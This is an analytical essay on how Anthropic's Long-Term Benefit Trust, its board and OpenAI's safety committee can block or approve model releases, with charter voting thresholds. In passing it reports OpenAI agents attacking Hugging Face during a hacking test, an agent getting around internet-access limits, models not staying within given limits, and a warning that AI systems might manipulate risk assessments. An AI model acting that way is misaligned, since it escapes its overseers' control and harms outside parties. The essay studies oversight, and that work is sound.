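If all six directors took part and no one could break a tie, at least one director elected by the Trust must have supported version 3.0 or abstained. But Liddell joined the board only 11 days before that version took effect, and the board may have voted before he arrived. Anthropic's changelog gives the date each version took effect, not the date of the vote. Without Liddell, the three directors whom the Trust did not elect could have passed it over the objections of the other two.

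Critics also object that directors owe their duties to the company, not to the trustees who elected them. This is true on every date in the table, but it damages the defence less than it might appear to. The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public interest, so their duties did not oblige them to drop the pause pledge, and a director could have voted in good faith to keep it. A director whom the trustees had chosen with great care could also have been persuaded by the collective action argument and voted to drop it. The board's approval is evidence of what the directors believed, but it does not show whether the trustees agreed.

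Replacing directors is also a drastic response to a change in a single clause. In May 2025 it would have been wholly disproportionate. The clause was a footnote, and the trustees had elected at most two directors, whose replacements could not have reversed the change alone. The case for replacing directors was far stronger in February 2026, because Anthropic was giving up the best-known promise in the policy. But the trustees would have had to dismiss directors they had recently chosen, including one who had served for less than two weeks.

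Control of the board therefore supports consultation best over several years. If a promise takes that long to restore, it may be missing during the months when it is needed.

### A veto in February 2026

If version 3.0 had required the Trust's approval, the 2025 policy would have stayed in force until the trustees agreed to replace it. They might have agreed at once, because the collective action argument is reasonable. Two of the three trustees also had backgrounds in national security and public policy, and people with those backgrounds may find the argument more natural than most people do. If they had agreed at once, the text would have been the same, but the trustees would have shared responsibility for it, and the public would have known that.

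If the trustees had liked some parts and disliked others, they could have bargained. In the numerical model of approval and consultation, a board that needs the trustees' consent has to move its proposal towards what they want. They might, for instance, have asked to keep their advance notice of releases, or asked for a duty to delay in a close race when an AI model passed some extreme level of danger. They might also have obtained their powers over external reviews in February instead of April.

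Rejecting the amendment outright would have kept the pause pledge in the policy. It would not necessarily have caused a pause, because under the old policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic admitted about Claude Opus 4.6 that those decisions were becoming a matter of judgment. Executives who thought the pledge was a mistake could have interpreted the evidence leniently and never found that a model had crossed the threshold. Rejection would also have blocked Risk Reports and the Trust's veto over marginal risk, which were part of the same amendment.

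Consultation may have worked well, with the trustees seeing several drafts and persuading the executives to include the veto over marginal risk. In that case, they deserve credit for some of the best parts of version 3.0. They may instead have objected to the whole document and failed to change it, or received a finished version a few days before the vote and had little to say. The published text is equally consistent with all three possibilities.

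It is also unclear who was consulted. If the consultation took place in the autumn, it probably included Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who left the Trust about a month before version 3.0 took effect. If it took place in February, one of the three people advising on the largest change in the policy's history was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had been a trustee for about a month and later became an Anthropic executive.

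## The power to stop a model's release

Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause settled some release decisions in advance. Under the policy that replaced it, executives make most release decisions case by case, so it matters more who can overrule them. OpenAI's executives also decide on releases, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation can stop a release.

| | Anthropic (policy of July 2026, before the listing) | OpenAI (rules of April and October 2025) |
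|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Staff, in a Risk Report | Staff, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone he designates |
| Who oversees the decision | The board and the Trust, usually told afterwards | The Safety and Security Committee, which can demand information |
| Who else can refuse | The board and the Trust, if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | The committee, for any model |

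### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's staff test its models and describe the dangers in a Risk Report. In the report, Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. Anthropic covers some models in updates between reports, and revised its approach to those updates in May 2026.

Weighing benefits against risks leaves a lot to judgment. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, because otherwise its choice of safeguards sets that limit implicitly. All twelve companies they studied scored below 25% on this point, though they assessed Anthropic's policy before the 2026 rewrite.

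The evidence may also become less reliable. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the results. The chief executive, the directors and the trustees would then all rely on the same doubtful evidence.

Once the report is ready, the policy requires both Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve the release, so on paper the officer could stop it alone. Jared Kaplan became the officer in October 2024. If he still holds the post, both decision-makers are Anthropic co-founders with a vote in Founder LLC.

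The trustees cannot dismiss either of the executives who approve releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's late-2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the Trust could not remove any employee, even after electing a majority of the board. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told the outlet that the founders did not want their company "to fall apart". This arrangement gave Anthropic stability but also made those executives harder to replace.

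The board and the Trust normally receive the report after the executives have decided. Under the policy's timetable, comments from any outside reviewers could arrive 37 days later, when customers may already have been using the model for a month. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ideally determine whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough, but it wants this for the whole industry and has not given any outsider that power over its own releases.

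Anthropic's board can still stop a release, because Delaware law puts the company's business under the board's direction. It could order Amodei to hold back a model or withdraw one already on sale. But a majority of directors would have to learn of the problem in time and vote for the order. An employee might warn them. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules, which added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

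Anthropic could probably afford to hold back a model for several months, though the delay would be expensive. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi says Anthropic plans to spend $252 billion in total on computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not it uses all of that computing. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, before the listing brought in more. But thezvi concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow the pace of AI development unless the rest of the industry did too. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary", which sounds stronger, but no outside body can directly hold him to it.

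### The board's safety and risk committee

The Standard reported that Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell made up the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board when the company filed in October 2026. The Trust elected Narasimhan and probably Liddell. The trustees can therefore replace both, unless one now holds the seat that also needs the nominating committee's consent.

A Delaware board can delegate most of its powers to a committee. Anthropic's board could let Narasimhan and Liddell block a release, or it could just ask them to study the risks and report. The Standard names the members but does not describe any power to block a release. Since ordinary releases need only the two executives' approval, the committee's role is probably mostly advisory.

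Two directors in an advisory role could still be valuable, because they can meet regularly and follow a model through months of testing. That would be harder for the full board, which has a company to supervise. The two directors could ask Amodei to wait, and if he refused, they could take the matter to the other five directors. This would work much better if they received the Risk Report before the executives decided, because afterwards they would have to persuade the board to reverse a launch that customers already knew about.

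The committee also has only two members, so if Narasimhan wanted a delay and Liddell did not, neither view would have a majority. A third member with experience of testing AI models would break ties and add knowledge that neither man has from his career.

### Notice before a model changes hands

Before the listing, Anthropic's charter entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares, as loops noted. An ordinary release probably does not trigger this right, because a transfer more naturally means giving another organisation the model's weights. People who use Claude online get answers from the model but don't receive a copy of it. Executives also approve ordinary releases, whereas Morley and colleagues describe the duty to give notice as applying to key actions by the board. Transferring the weights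 is more dangerous than an ordinary release in one respect, because Anthropic could not take back a copy that someone else controlled.

The charter in force in 2024 gave the Trust five calendar days to act before a transfer of shares carrying at least half the votes. In that time, the trustees could question the executives and call the directors, but they could not complete their usual search for a new director, which has taken months.

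The trustees could remove directors much faster, and occasionally that might be enough. By default, Delaware law requires a majority of a board's seats to be represented before it can act, so a board of seven needs four directors. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic had six directors, three of them elected by the Trust. If the trustees had removed those three, the remaining directors could not have approved a transfer unless the company's bylaws allowed a smaller quorum.

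This would have been a desperate measure, because it would also have stopped the board from making any other decision. If the quorum had been smaller, the remaining directors could have acted unopposed. The measure became less promising after the listing, because the trustees can freely remove only three of the seven directors, and the other four are enough for a quorum. It is also unclear whether the charter adopted for the listing kept the duty to notify the Trust.

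### Which decisions the Trust can block

On 22 October 2026, shortly before Anthropic's public filing, Theo Francis of The Wall Street Journal wrote that the Trust could fill the board and block important decisions. Bilanz published his article in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The rules in force at the time support a fairly narrow version of his claim.

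| Decision | How the Trust could block it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Going ahead with a model largely because rival models pose similar risks | Refuse to approve the Risk Report |
| Choosing outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Refuse to approve the reviewers |
| Converting the Trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares | Refuse consent under the charter |
| A merger or another step that needs a board vote | Rely on the directors it had elected to vote against it |

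Only the first of these directly concerns a model's release, and whether it applies depends on how the company justifies the release. Suppose a new model could help people with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. If Anthropic concludes that its safeguards will prevent this, the two executives can approve the release. If it concludes that the safeguards are weak but that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the trustees must also agree.

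Executives who wanted to avoid a refusal would therefore have a reason to be optimistic about their safeguards. Outside reviewers might notice the optimism, but possibly only after the release. A rule based on how dangerous a model is would be harder to avoid. For example, Anthropic could require the Trust's approval for every model above a certain level of capability, however the company justified the release.

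A merger needs the approval of a majority of the board, so the Trust's directors can block one by withholding their votes, but a model release goes ahead unless a majority of the board intervenes. Financial Express reported in November that the Trust does not manage Anthropic's daily operations, and under the company's rules most releases count as daily operations.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI describes its procedure in the Preparedness Framework, a safety policy similar in purpose to Anthropic's. Under the April 2025 version, staff test models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

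The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI employees, reviews the test results and the safeguards. It recommends whether to release the model and whether to add protections first. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can reject its advice. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision.

On paper, that makes the group a weaker check than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose agreement Anthropic's rules require. But under either system, employees who report to a chief executive are badly placed to stop him. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the more important protection because it can overrule the chief executive.

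These rules may have changed. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI planned to revise them after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face is a website where developers share models.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after Jan Leike resigned. Leike had led a team working on the safety of future AI systems and said that safety had taken second place to new products. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the committee's first four members, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He left the committee in September 2024, when OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter. OpenAI said at the time that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

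When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its Safety and Security Committee became part of the Foundation's board, not the board of the business. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

Under the 2025 terms, the committee can object simply because the evidence for safety seems poor. This is the most valuable part of its power, because executives write the thresholds and tests may miss a danger that nobody thought to look for. If the committee could act only when a model failed a test, lax thresholds or incomplete tests would limit what it could do.

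Kolter's colleagues on the committee in late 2025 were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. Kolter studies how to make AI systems resist manipulation, and Nakasone knows cybersecurity well, so the committee has more relevant technical experience than Anthropic's Trust.

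The committee's independence is limited, because the three members other than Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board and could outvote him. However, executives approve ordinary releases without a vote of that board, so the three would not usually be reversing their own decision if they stopped one.

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay releases until particular safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed explanation of why a model is dangerous could help someone misuse it. Disclosing how many releases the committee reviewed and delayed each year would not create that risk.

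### OpenAI's pauses and the Astra models

OpenAI held back a lot of work in August and September 2026, mostly involving GPT-6 Astra and related models. These decisions should be the best available evidence of whether the committee uses its power to stop a release.

| Announced or reported | What OpenAI held back | Reason or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | It could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity |
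| 18 August | Training to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | The decision followed the attack on Hugging Face |
| 1 September | Astra's full cyber abilities, except for a small group of testers | Astra had reached the Critical level |
| By 25 September | Other training, testing and use of software tools by its most capable models | An AI agent had got around limits on its internet access |
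| 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given |

Published accounts attribute these decisions to OpenAI as a company, and there appears to be no record of the committee ordering any of them.

*Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's decisions in August to pause training and delay its largest run. The 2025 framework required safeguards during the development of models at the Critical level, so pausing work on a model that might be Critical was consistent with it. The framework also gave executives the authority to make such a decision, so the pause does not show that anyone overruled them.

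OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, two days after classifying it as Critical. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group would get the model's full abilities. The committee can require safeguards like this limited release. But executives and the Safety Advisory Group could have chosen the same limits themselves, and commercial customers would have wanted the rest of the model whoever set them.

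The reason for the late September pause is less certain. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident it had added enough safeguards.

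The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest thing to a test of the committee's main power. OpenAI had planned a public release, but its own tests gave it a safety reason to stop. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company gave up the October date. OpenAI kept developing Astra models, and thezvi was already expecting a version 6.2 after Anthropic's October filing.

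The committee may still have influenced the decision, because a veto can have an effect without being used, as in the numerical model of approval rights. Altman might have dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because he expected Kolter's committee to reject it. Or the committee might have asked him privately to delay it, and he agreed.

He may also have had enough reasons without the committee. OpenAI had just suffered several embarrassing incidents, and another could have led to lawsuits, tighter regulation or the loss of customers. The decisions in August and September show that OpenAI's management will sometimes accept a costly delay, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if management wanted to release a model and the committee disagreed.

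Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities that summer and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses are also hard to interpret. The company's safety policy let executives pause work without the Trust's approval, and a right to refuse releases would not have given the trustees a say either.

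The July attack on Hugging Face also showed that a committee with the power to stop a release can be too late to prevent harm if it first examines a model just before launch. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities, before OpenAI had released the model to customers. To prevent harm before release, a committee has to review the conditions under which a company trains and tests its models, including how well it isolates them from the internet.

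### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

An approval right can also fail simply because a company goes ahead without approval. Microsoft and OpenAI needed approval from their joint Deployment Safety Board before either company deployed their most capable models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without that approval.

Kevin Roose's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* made this public in The New York Times in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose he had heard that Microsoft had skipped the review. He also said the safety board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

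Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article came out, Microsoft investigated further and confirmed that Bing had run a small trial that included results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand. OpenAI defended its safety record in general terms.

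Microsoft's first denial may have been an honest mistake, but that would also be worrying. If the company's spokesman could not find out which model its search engine had used, a small safety board would have had little chance of learning this unless somebody told them.

OpenAI's directors had also learned of the breach by accident. In her book *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey writes that an employee asked one of them about it as the director was leaving a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. According to Hagey, Altman had also told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

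Hagey describes a later dispute about whether the rule applied to GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model. Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had said the model did not need the safety board's approval. Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman this.

The test in India raises the same problem of definition. The people trying the new Bing were members of the public, and Kokotajlo's account suggests that some of them encountered its faults. An engineer might still see a small trial as testing rather than deployment, especially if most users will never notice it. A rule on approval should therefore cover the first use by anyone outside the company, however small the trial.

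A rule that the oversight body must approve releases does little if engineers can launch a model without that approval. Banks deal with a similar problem by requiring two people to authorise a large payment, so that one careless or dishonest employee cannot send the money. In its 2024 security plans, Anthropic proposed requiring more than one person's authorisation for access to its models' weights. An AI company could apply the same idea to releases, with a system that makes a model available to outside users only after a member of the oversight body has entered a separate approval.

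The oversight body would need its own staff to check what it was approving, and engineers would need a quick way to withdraw a faulty model without waiting for permission. The arrangement could also restrain the chief executive. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says that once models can automate the work of large research teams, companies should have controls that make it hard for even the chief executive to get around the company's rules on using AI. Anthropic has not committed to meeting those recommendations unilaterally.

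## Who can change or abolish the body

When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it disclosed that stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe. Such changes would require "sufficiently large supermajorities" of the stockholders, and the required share of the vote would rise as the Trust's power grew. Anthropic did not give the percentages.

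The failsafe affects every other right the trustees have. The trustees can replace directors, but directors have little reason to fear this if the stockholders can respond by abolishing the Trust.

### Three ways to change the Trust

According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between Anthropic and the Trust all used the same rules for important amendments. In 2023, materially changing the Trust required one of three combinations of consent.

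| Who had to agree | Could it happen against the trustees' wishes? | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees and the stockholders | No | At any time |
| The trustees and the directors | No | Until the Trust could elect a majority of the board |
| A supermajority of the stockholders | Yes | At any time, but the supermajority grew |

The second combination expired in November 2024, when the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. From then on, the trustees could have chosen directors who would agree to enlarge the Trust's powers, so the directors' consent would have been a weak check.

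The lawyers justified the third combination on the grounds that nobody had run a company this way before and the trustees might use their power badly. If the trustees came to believe that all AI research was wrong, they could elect directors who closed Anthropic's laboratories for good. Stockholders could not vote out those directors, whom only the Trust elects, or the trustees, who choose their own successors. The failsafe would be the only remedy short of a lawsuit.

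The lawyers also said the required majority would grow because Anthropic would learn from experience whether the Trust worked, and because a firm commitment would matter more as its models became more powerful. This is a sensible way to set up an experiment, provided the failsafe is hard to use by the time the models are dangerous.

### The argument that the Trust may be powerless

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might have no real power over anything the stockholders cared about. Anthropic had said that a supermajority of stockholders could overrule the trustees, but not how large the supermajority had to be or who held the voting shares. If a few friendly investors and executives held most of the votes, they could easily reach even a high threshold.

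He added that stockholders might never have to use the failsafe, because trustees who expected to lose their powers after a serious confrontation might avoid one. Outsiders would then see only a Trust that agreed with the company. He said the Trust should not necessarily have as much power as possible, but he objected to keeping the percentages secret, because he could hardly see how publishing them would hurt Anthropic unless they were embarrassing.

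Some replies defended the Trust, arguing that a failsafe requiring a very large majority is a reasonable compromise, since no group of five people should have unlimited control of such a company. They also argued that some of the trustees would probably have refused to join a sham. This second argument is fairly weak, because a trustee could read the agreement, join in good faith and still underestimate how the stockholders would behave in a crisis.

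Other readers were more pessimistic than Stein-Perlman. They suspected that the board itself had little power over Anthropic's executives and staff, and doubted that Google and Amazon would have invested billions in a company whose trustees might halt its work for years. But if the possible gains are large enough, investors often back a company they think could fail completely. The investments show that Google and Amazon thought a long pause unlikely, which they could have believed even if the trustees had the power to cause one.

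Anthropic's lawyer Brian Israel said that Google and Amazon held no voting shares, so they would not count towards a supermajority. This excluded the two investors with the most obvious commercial reason to oppose a pause, and left the decision to a smaller group in which the founders' votes counted for more.

### The thresholds in the charter

A few weeks later Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and published the percentages. An amendment that changed the Trust's rights had to meet the "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders could meet it by winning separate votes in three groups or by winning a very large majority of all stockholders voting together.

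| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **First way: all three groups agree** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| **Second way: one combined vote** | At least 75% | At least 85% |

The combined vote excluded the Trust's own stock, as well as preferred shares without general voting rights. The thresholds rose a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. During that year, the trustees had their full power over the board but only the weaker protection of the lower thresholds. Anthropic had said the thresholds would rise "as" the Trust's power phased in, and AI Lab Watch said this description would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to these figures.

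The seven founders owned almost equal amounts of stock at the end of September 2026, according to holdings listed by Financial Express. If their voting stock was divided the same way earlier, any four of them had more than half of it. Five would have had just under 72%, so from November 2025 it would have taken six founders to reach 75%, and any two could have prevented the founders' group from agreeing.

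Suppose, as an invented example, that the founders had 40% of the votes, Series A investors 10%, other preferred investors 30%, and employees and other common stockholders 20%. Under the earlier thresholds, slightly more than half of each of the first three groups, or a little over 40% of all votes, could strip the Trust of its powers even if everyone else opposed it. Under the later thresholds, the same method would take at least 57.5%. In both periods, the "supermajority" could be far smaller than the 75% or 85% required in the combined vote, because employees had no say in the three-group method.

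The Series A group was therefore an important protection. It had invested $124 million in Anthropic in 2021, a small sum by the company's later standards. Its members included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on the dangers of AI. An investor like him would probably be harder to persuade than a venture fund that mainly wanted a return. If more than half of the Series A stock opposed a change, it could pass only by the combined vote.

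Stein-Perlman later tried to work out who held how many votes, but public information was not enough. He still came to think, tentatively, that the threshold was "super reasonable", he wrote in a comment on AI Lab Watch's post about the charter. He wanted Anthropic to announce any major change to the Trust promptly. He also asked it to publish the trust agreement, or at least to let an outsider he trusted read it in confidence and report any serious problems.

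### The board's part in an amendment

Stockholders could not amend the Trust's rights in the charter on their own, because at least 75% of the board also had to approve. AI Lab Watch thought this requirement would protect the Trust well once the Trust had elected three of five directors. How much it protects the Trust depends on the size of the board and how many directors the Trust has elected.

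| Board | Directors needed for 75% | Elected by the Trust | Trust-elected directors who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four directors, June 2024 | 3 | 1 | None |
| Five directors, as first planned | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Six directors, September 2026 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Seven directors, with no vacancy | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The table assumes that Anthropic kept the 75% rule when it rewrote the charter in September 2026. It counts only the directors in office and treats Chris Liddell as the Trust's choice. If the rule counted empty seats too, even the June 2024 board could not have acted without the Trust's one director.

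The trustees' slowness in electing directors was therefore more dangerous than it seemed at the time. In the summer of 2024, the other three directors may have been able to give the board's approval by themselves, and stockholders had to meet only the lower thresholds, though nobody is known to have tried this.

### Is there an override in the charter at all?

One article of Anthropic's 2024 charter set out the votes needed to amend the Trust's rights. Another seemed to prevent Anthropic from taking power away from whoever held the Class T stock while that stock existed, and only the Trust could decide to convert it. Stein-Perlman could not reconcile the two articles. He wrote that this reading "seems crazy" and that he had probably misunderstood something.

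loops reached much the same reading of the September 2026 charter, and did not treat it as a mistake. That post, from before the filing, found no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock took the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several other classes. On this reading, the supermajority is an extra requirement and not a substitute for the trustees' agreement. It even restrains the trustees, who could not give up the Trust's power without the stockholders' approval.

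Delaware law also normally gives the holders of a class of stock a separate vote on any charter amendment that would damage that class's rights. The Trust is the only holder of Class T stock, so it could reject such an amendment.

The failsafe must then be elsewhere, and loops inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by 7 October 2026. The agreement could, for example, oblige the trustees to consent to a conversion once enough stockholders demanded it, or let stockholders dissolve the Trust. Either provision would leave the trustees' protection in the charter intact but take away their freedom to use it. Since the lawyers described one set of amendment rules for all the documents, the trust agreement probably used the percentages that Stein-Perlman found in the charter.

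It is less clear whether changing the trust agreement also required the board's approval. The lawyers described the failsafe as a decision by stockholders, without mentioning directors. If that description was precise, stockholders could have avoided the 75% board vote by changing the trust agreement instead of the charter. Stein-Perlman worried about this in 2024, writing that the board vote protected the Trust against changes to the charter but not necessarily against what might be in the trust agreement.

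A merger might also get round the charter. Delaware courts have let companies remove a class's rights by merging into a new company, without a separate vote by that class, unless the charter clearly forbids it. Stein-Perlman thought the charter's protections for the Class T stock looked good, but he is not a lawyer and said he would probably miss a well-hidden loophole. The Trust's best defence is that the directors it has elected can vote against the merger.

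### The founders and employees after the listing

Anthropic replaced much of this structure when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The old thresholds depended on preferred stock, but the filing of 26 October describes only classes of common stock, so no one needed the Series A investors' agreement as a group anymore.

Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders, through their Class F share, and the employees, through their Class E shares, can together overrule the Trust. The filing's cover is consistent with this but does not confirm it. Anthropic says there that the Class E shares carry votes only on "certain limited matters", without listing those matters or the majority they require. Changes to the Trust would be an obvious candidate, since Anthropic would have little reason to create a special class of employee stock just for votes on routine business.

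If Mowshowitz is right, the founders cannot overrule the Trust without the employees, despite holding a majority of the general vote. But the founders' own part has become easier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported, from an early copy of the filing, that a majority vote of the seven founders directs the Class F share. Four founders are now enough, whereas the three-group method required about six just before the listing.

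If the trustees wanted to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive, he and his sister Daniela would need two more founders to vote the Class F share against the Trust, since they each have one of the seven votes in Founder LLC. All seven founders left OpenAI together and have stayed together since, which suggests that two more votes would not be hard to find. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a founder with a personal interest would have to abstain.

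The employees would then decide. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and their votes are very unequal. Mowshowitz writes that how many Class E shares an employee has depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Early employees who received a lot of stock and pledged much of it would therefore have the most votes.

Giving these people a say has some advantages, since they understand the models far better than most investors do, and those who have pledged a fortune to charity have shown that they care about more than money. But they work for a company the founders run, and may not want to vote against the chief executive. Their pledged stock also makes a larger gift if the share price rises, so the pledge doesn't remove the incentive to put growth ahead of caution.

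Only insiders, not ordinary investors, now seem able to overrule the Trust. In 2023 the lawyers said the failsafe would protect stockholders' interests, and the three-group method required outside investors to agree. Anthropic warned in the filing that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relayed a CNBC report. Anthropic also described the structure as having no direct precedent among public companies.

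### When founders leave

The founders can lose their special votes. International Business Times reported that if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The whole process takes about a year and a half.

The founders can keep the Class F share indefinitely as long as at least three of them remain. If only three remain and each still has one vote, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote. During the share's final year and a half, a single remaining founder might do so alone. The power to overrule the Trust could therefore pass to fewer people as founders leave, then end abruptly.

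The votes attached to the Class F share do not depend on how much other stock the founders own, UA.News reported. The founders generally have to keep their ordinary shares for up to 365 days after the listing, according to The Tech Portal, but after that they could in principle sell all of them and still control the general vote.

The override that Mowshowitz describes ends once both special classes are gone. Unless the trust agreement still contains a failsafe for ordinary stockholders, the trustees would probably then have to consent to any reduction in their powers. The Trust would then be at its most secure, with a majority of the board and no founders to restrain it.

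### If the Class T share disappears

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T stock will be eliminated, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to the filing as quoted by KSL. The trustees could agree to give up the stock, or others could overrule them. If the stock were eliminated while the founders still had their Class F share, they would presumably elect the directors who now answer to the Trust, since the founders have a majority in general elections.

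The filing also covers the case where someone who does not share Anthropic's mission acquires the Class T stock. KSL reported that the directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". That protects the company's stated purpose better than it protects the public, because directors can balance the required interests in many ways, and the new holder could choose directors who gave safety very little weight.

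Anthropic's public benefit purpose can also change. Since 2020, Delaware law has by default let a public benefit corporation become an ordinary company if the board and a simple majority of the voting stock agree. Anthropic's charter may set a stricter requirement, such as a vote of the Class E shares. If it does not, founders who had already removed the Trust could supply the stockholder majority alone.

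The plan to divide the board into three groups with staggered terms after the founders have gone makes most sense as a defence against a hostile buyer if the Class T share has disappeared. While the Trust elects a majority of the directors, a hostile buyer cannot take over the board however much Class A stock it owns. Without the Class T share, the buyer could, but the staggered terms would slow it down. The delay would give the company more time to find another buyer or persuade stockholders to refuse, but it would not stop a patient bidder.

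### Who would have to agree

The votes needed to take away the Trust's board seats have changed substantially in less than two years. The figures for the first two dates in the table below are based on the three-group method and on the assumption that the trust agreement had the same thresholds as the charter. Stockholders could instead have used the combined vote of 75% or, later, 85%.

| Date | Founders | Other people | Trustees |
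|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About four of seven | More than half of the Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock | Not needed |
| Early November 2026, before the listing | About six of seven | Half of the Series A stock and three-quarters of the other voting preferred stock | Not needed |
| After the listing, on Mowshowitz's reading | Four of seven | Employees with Class E shares; required majority unclear | Not needed |
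| After the Class F and Class E shares have gone | None | Ordinary stockholders, if a failsafe for them remains | Probably needed if it does not |

The thresholds of November 2025 gave the Trust its best protection before the founders' departure, and they lasted about a year. The employees' vote may require a large enough majority to make the new arrangement stronger. But under the old method, the founders would have needed the support of both the investors who had funded Anthropic out of concern about AI and the later investors who wanted a return. The founders and their employees are more likely to agree with each other in a dispute with the trustees.

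### How easy should abolition be?

There are strong reasons to keep some way to abolish the Trust. In August 2026, after Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left, three people could fill four of the seven seats on the board of one of the world's most valuable companies. Nobody outside that group had elected them. If they began to favour a government, a rival company or their own friends, a Trust that no one could change would protect the abuse. Circumstances may also change for good reasons, for example if a public regulator takes over deciding when a model is safe to release.

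Investors had a good reason to want a failsafe in 2023. Anthropic was young and needed their money, and few people will put hundreds of millions of dollars into a business that strangers might shut down without appeal. That argument is weaker now. Buyers made Anthropic's public offering a record (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), even though they apparently have no vote on overruling the trustees.

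However, a failsafe is most likely to fail the public in the cases for which Anthropic created the Trust. No one will go to the trouble of abolishing the Trust if the trustees' directors delay a minor product by a week. But the people who can overrule them have much more to gain from doing so if the directors hold back the company's most valuable model for a year. The Trust could therefore win many small disputes and still lose the most important one under the same rules.

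The founders' financial stake gives some idea of the temptation they face. Their Class A stock, including some options, is about 13% of the total that International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* gave for the terms planned on 10 November. It was worth about $141 billion at the offering price, so a safety delay that cut the share price by a tenth would cost them about $14 billion.

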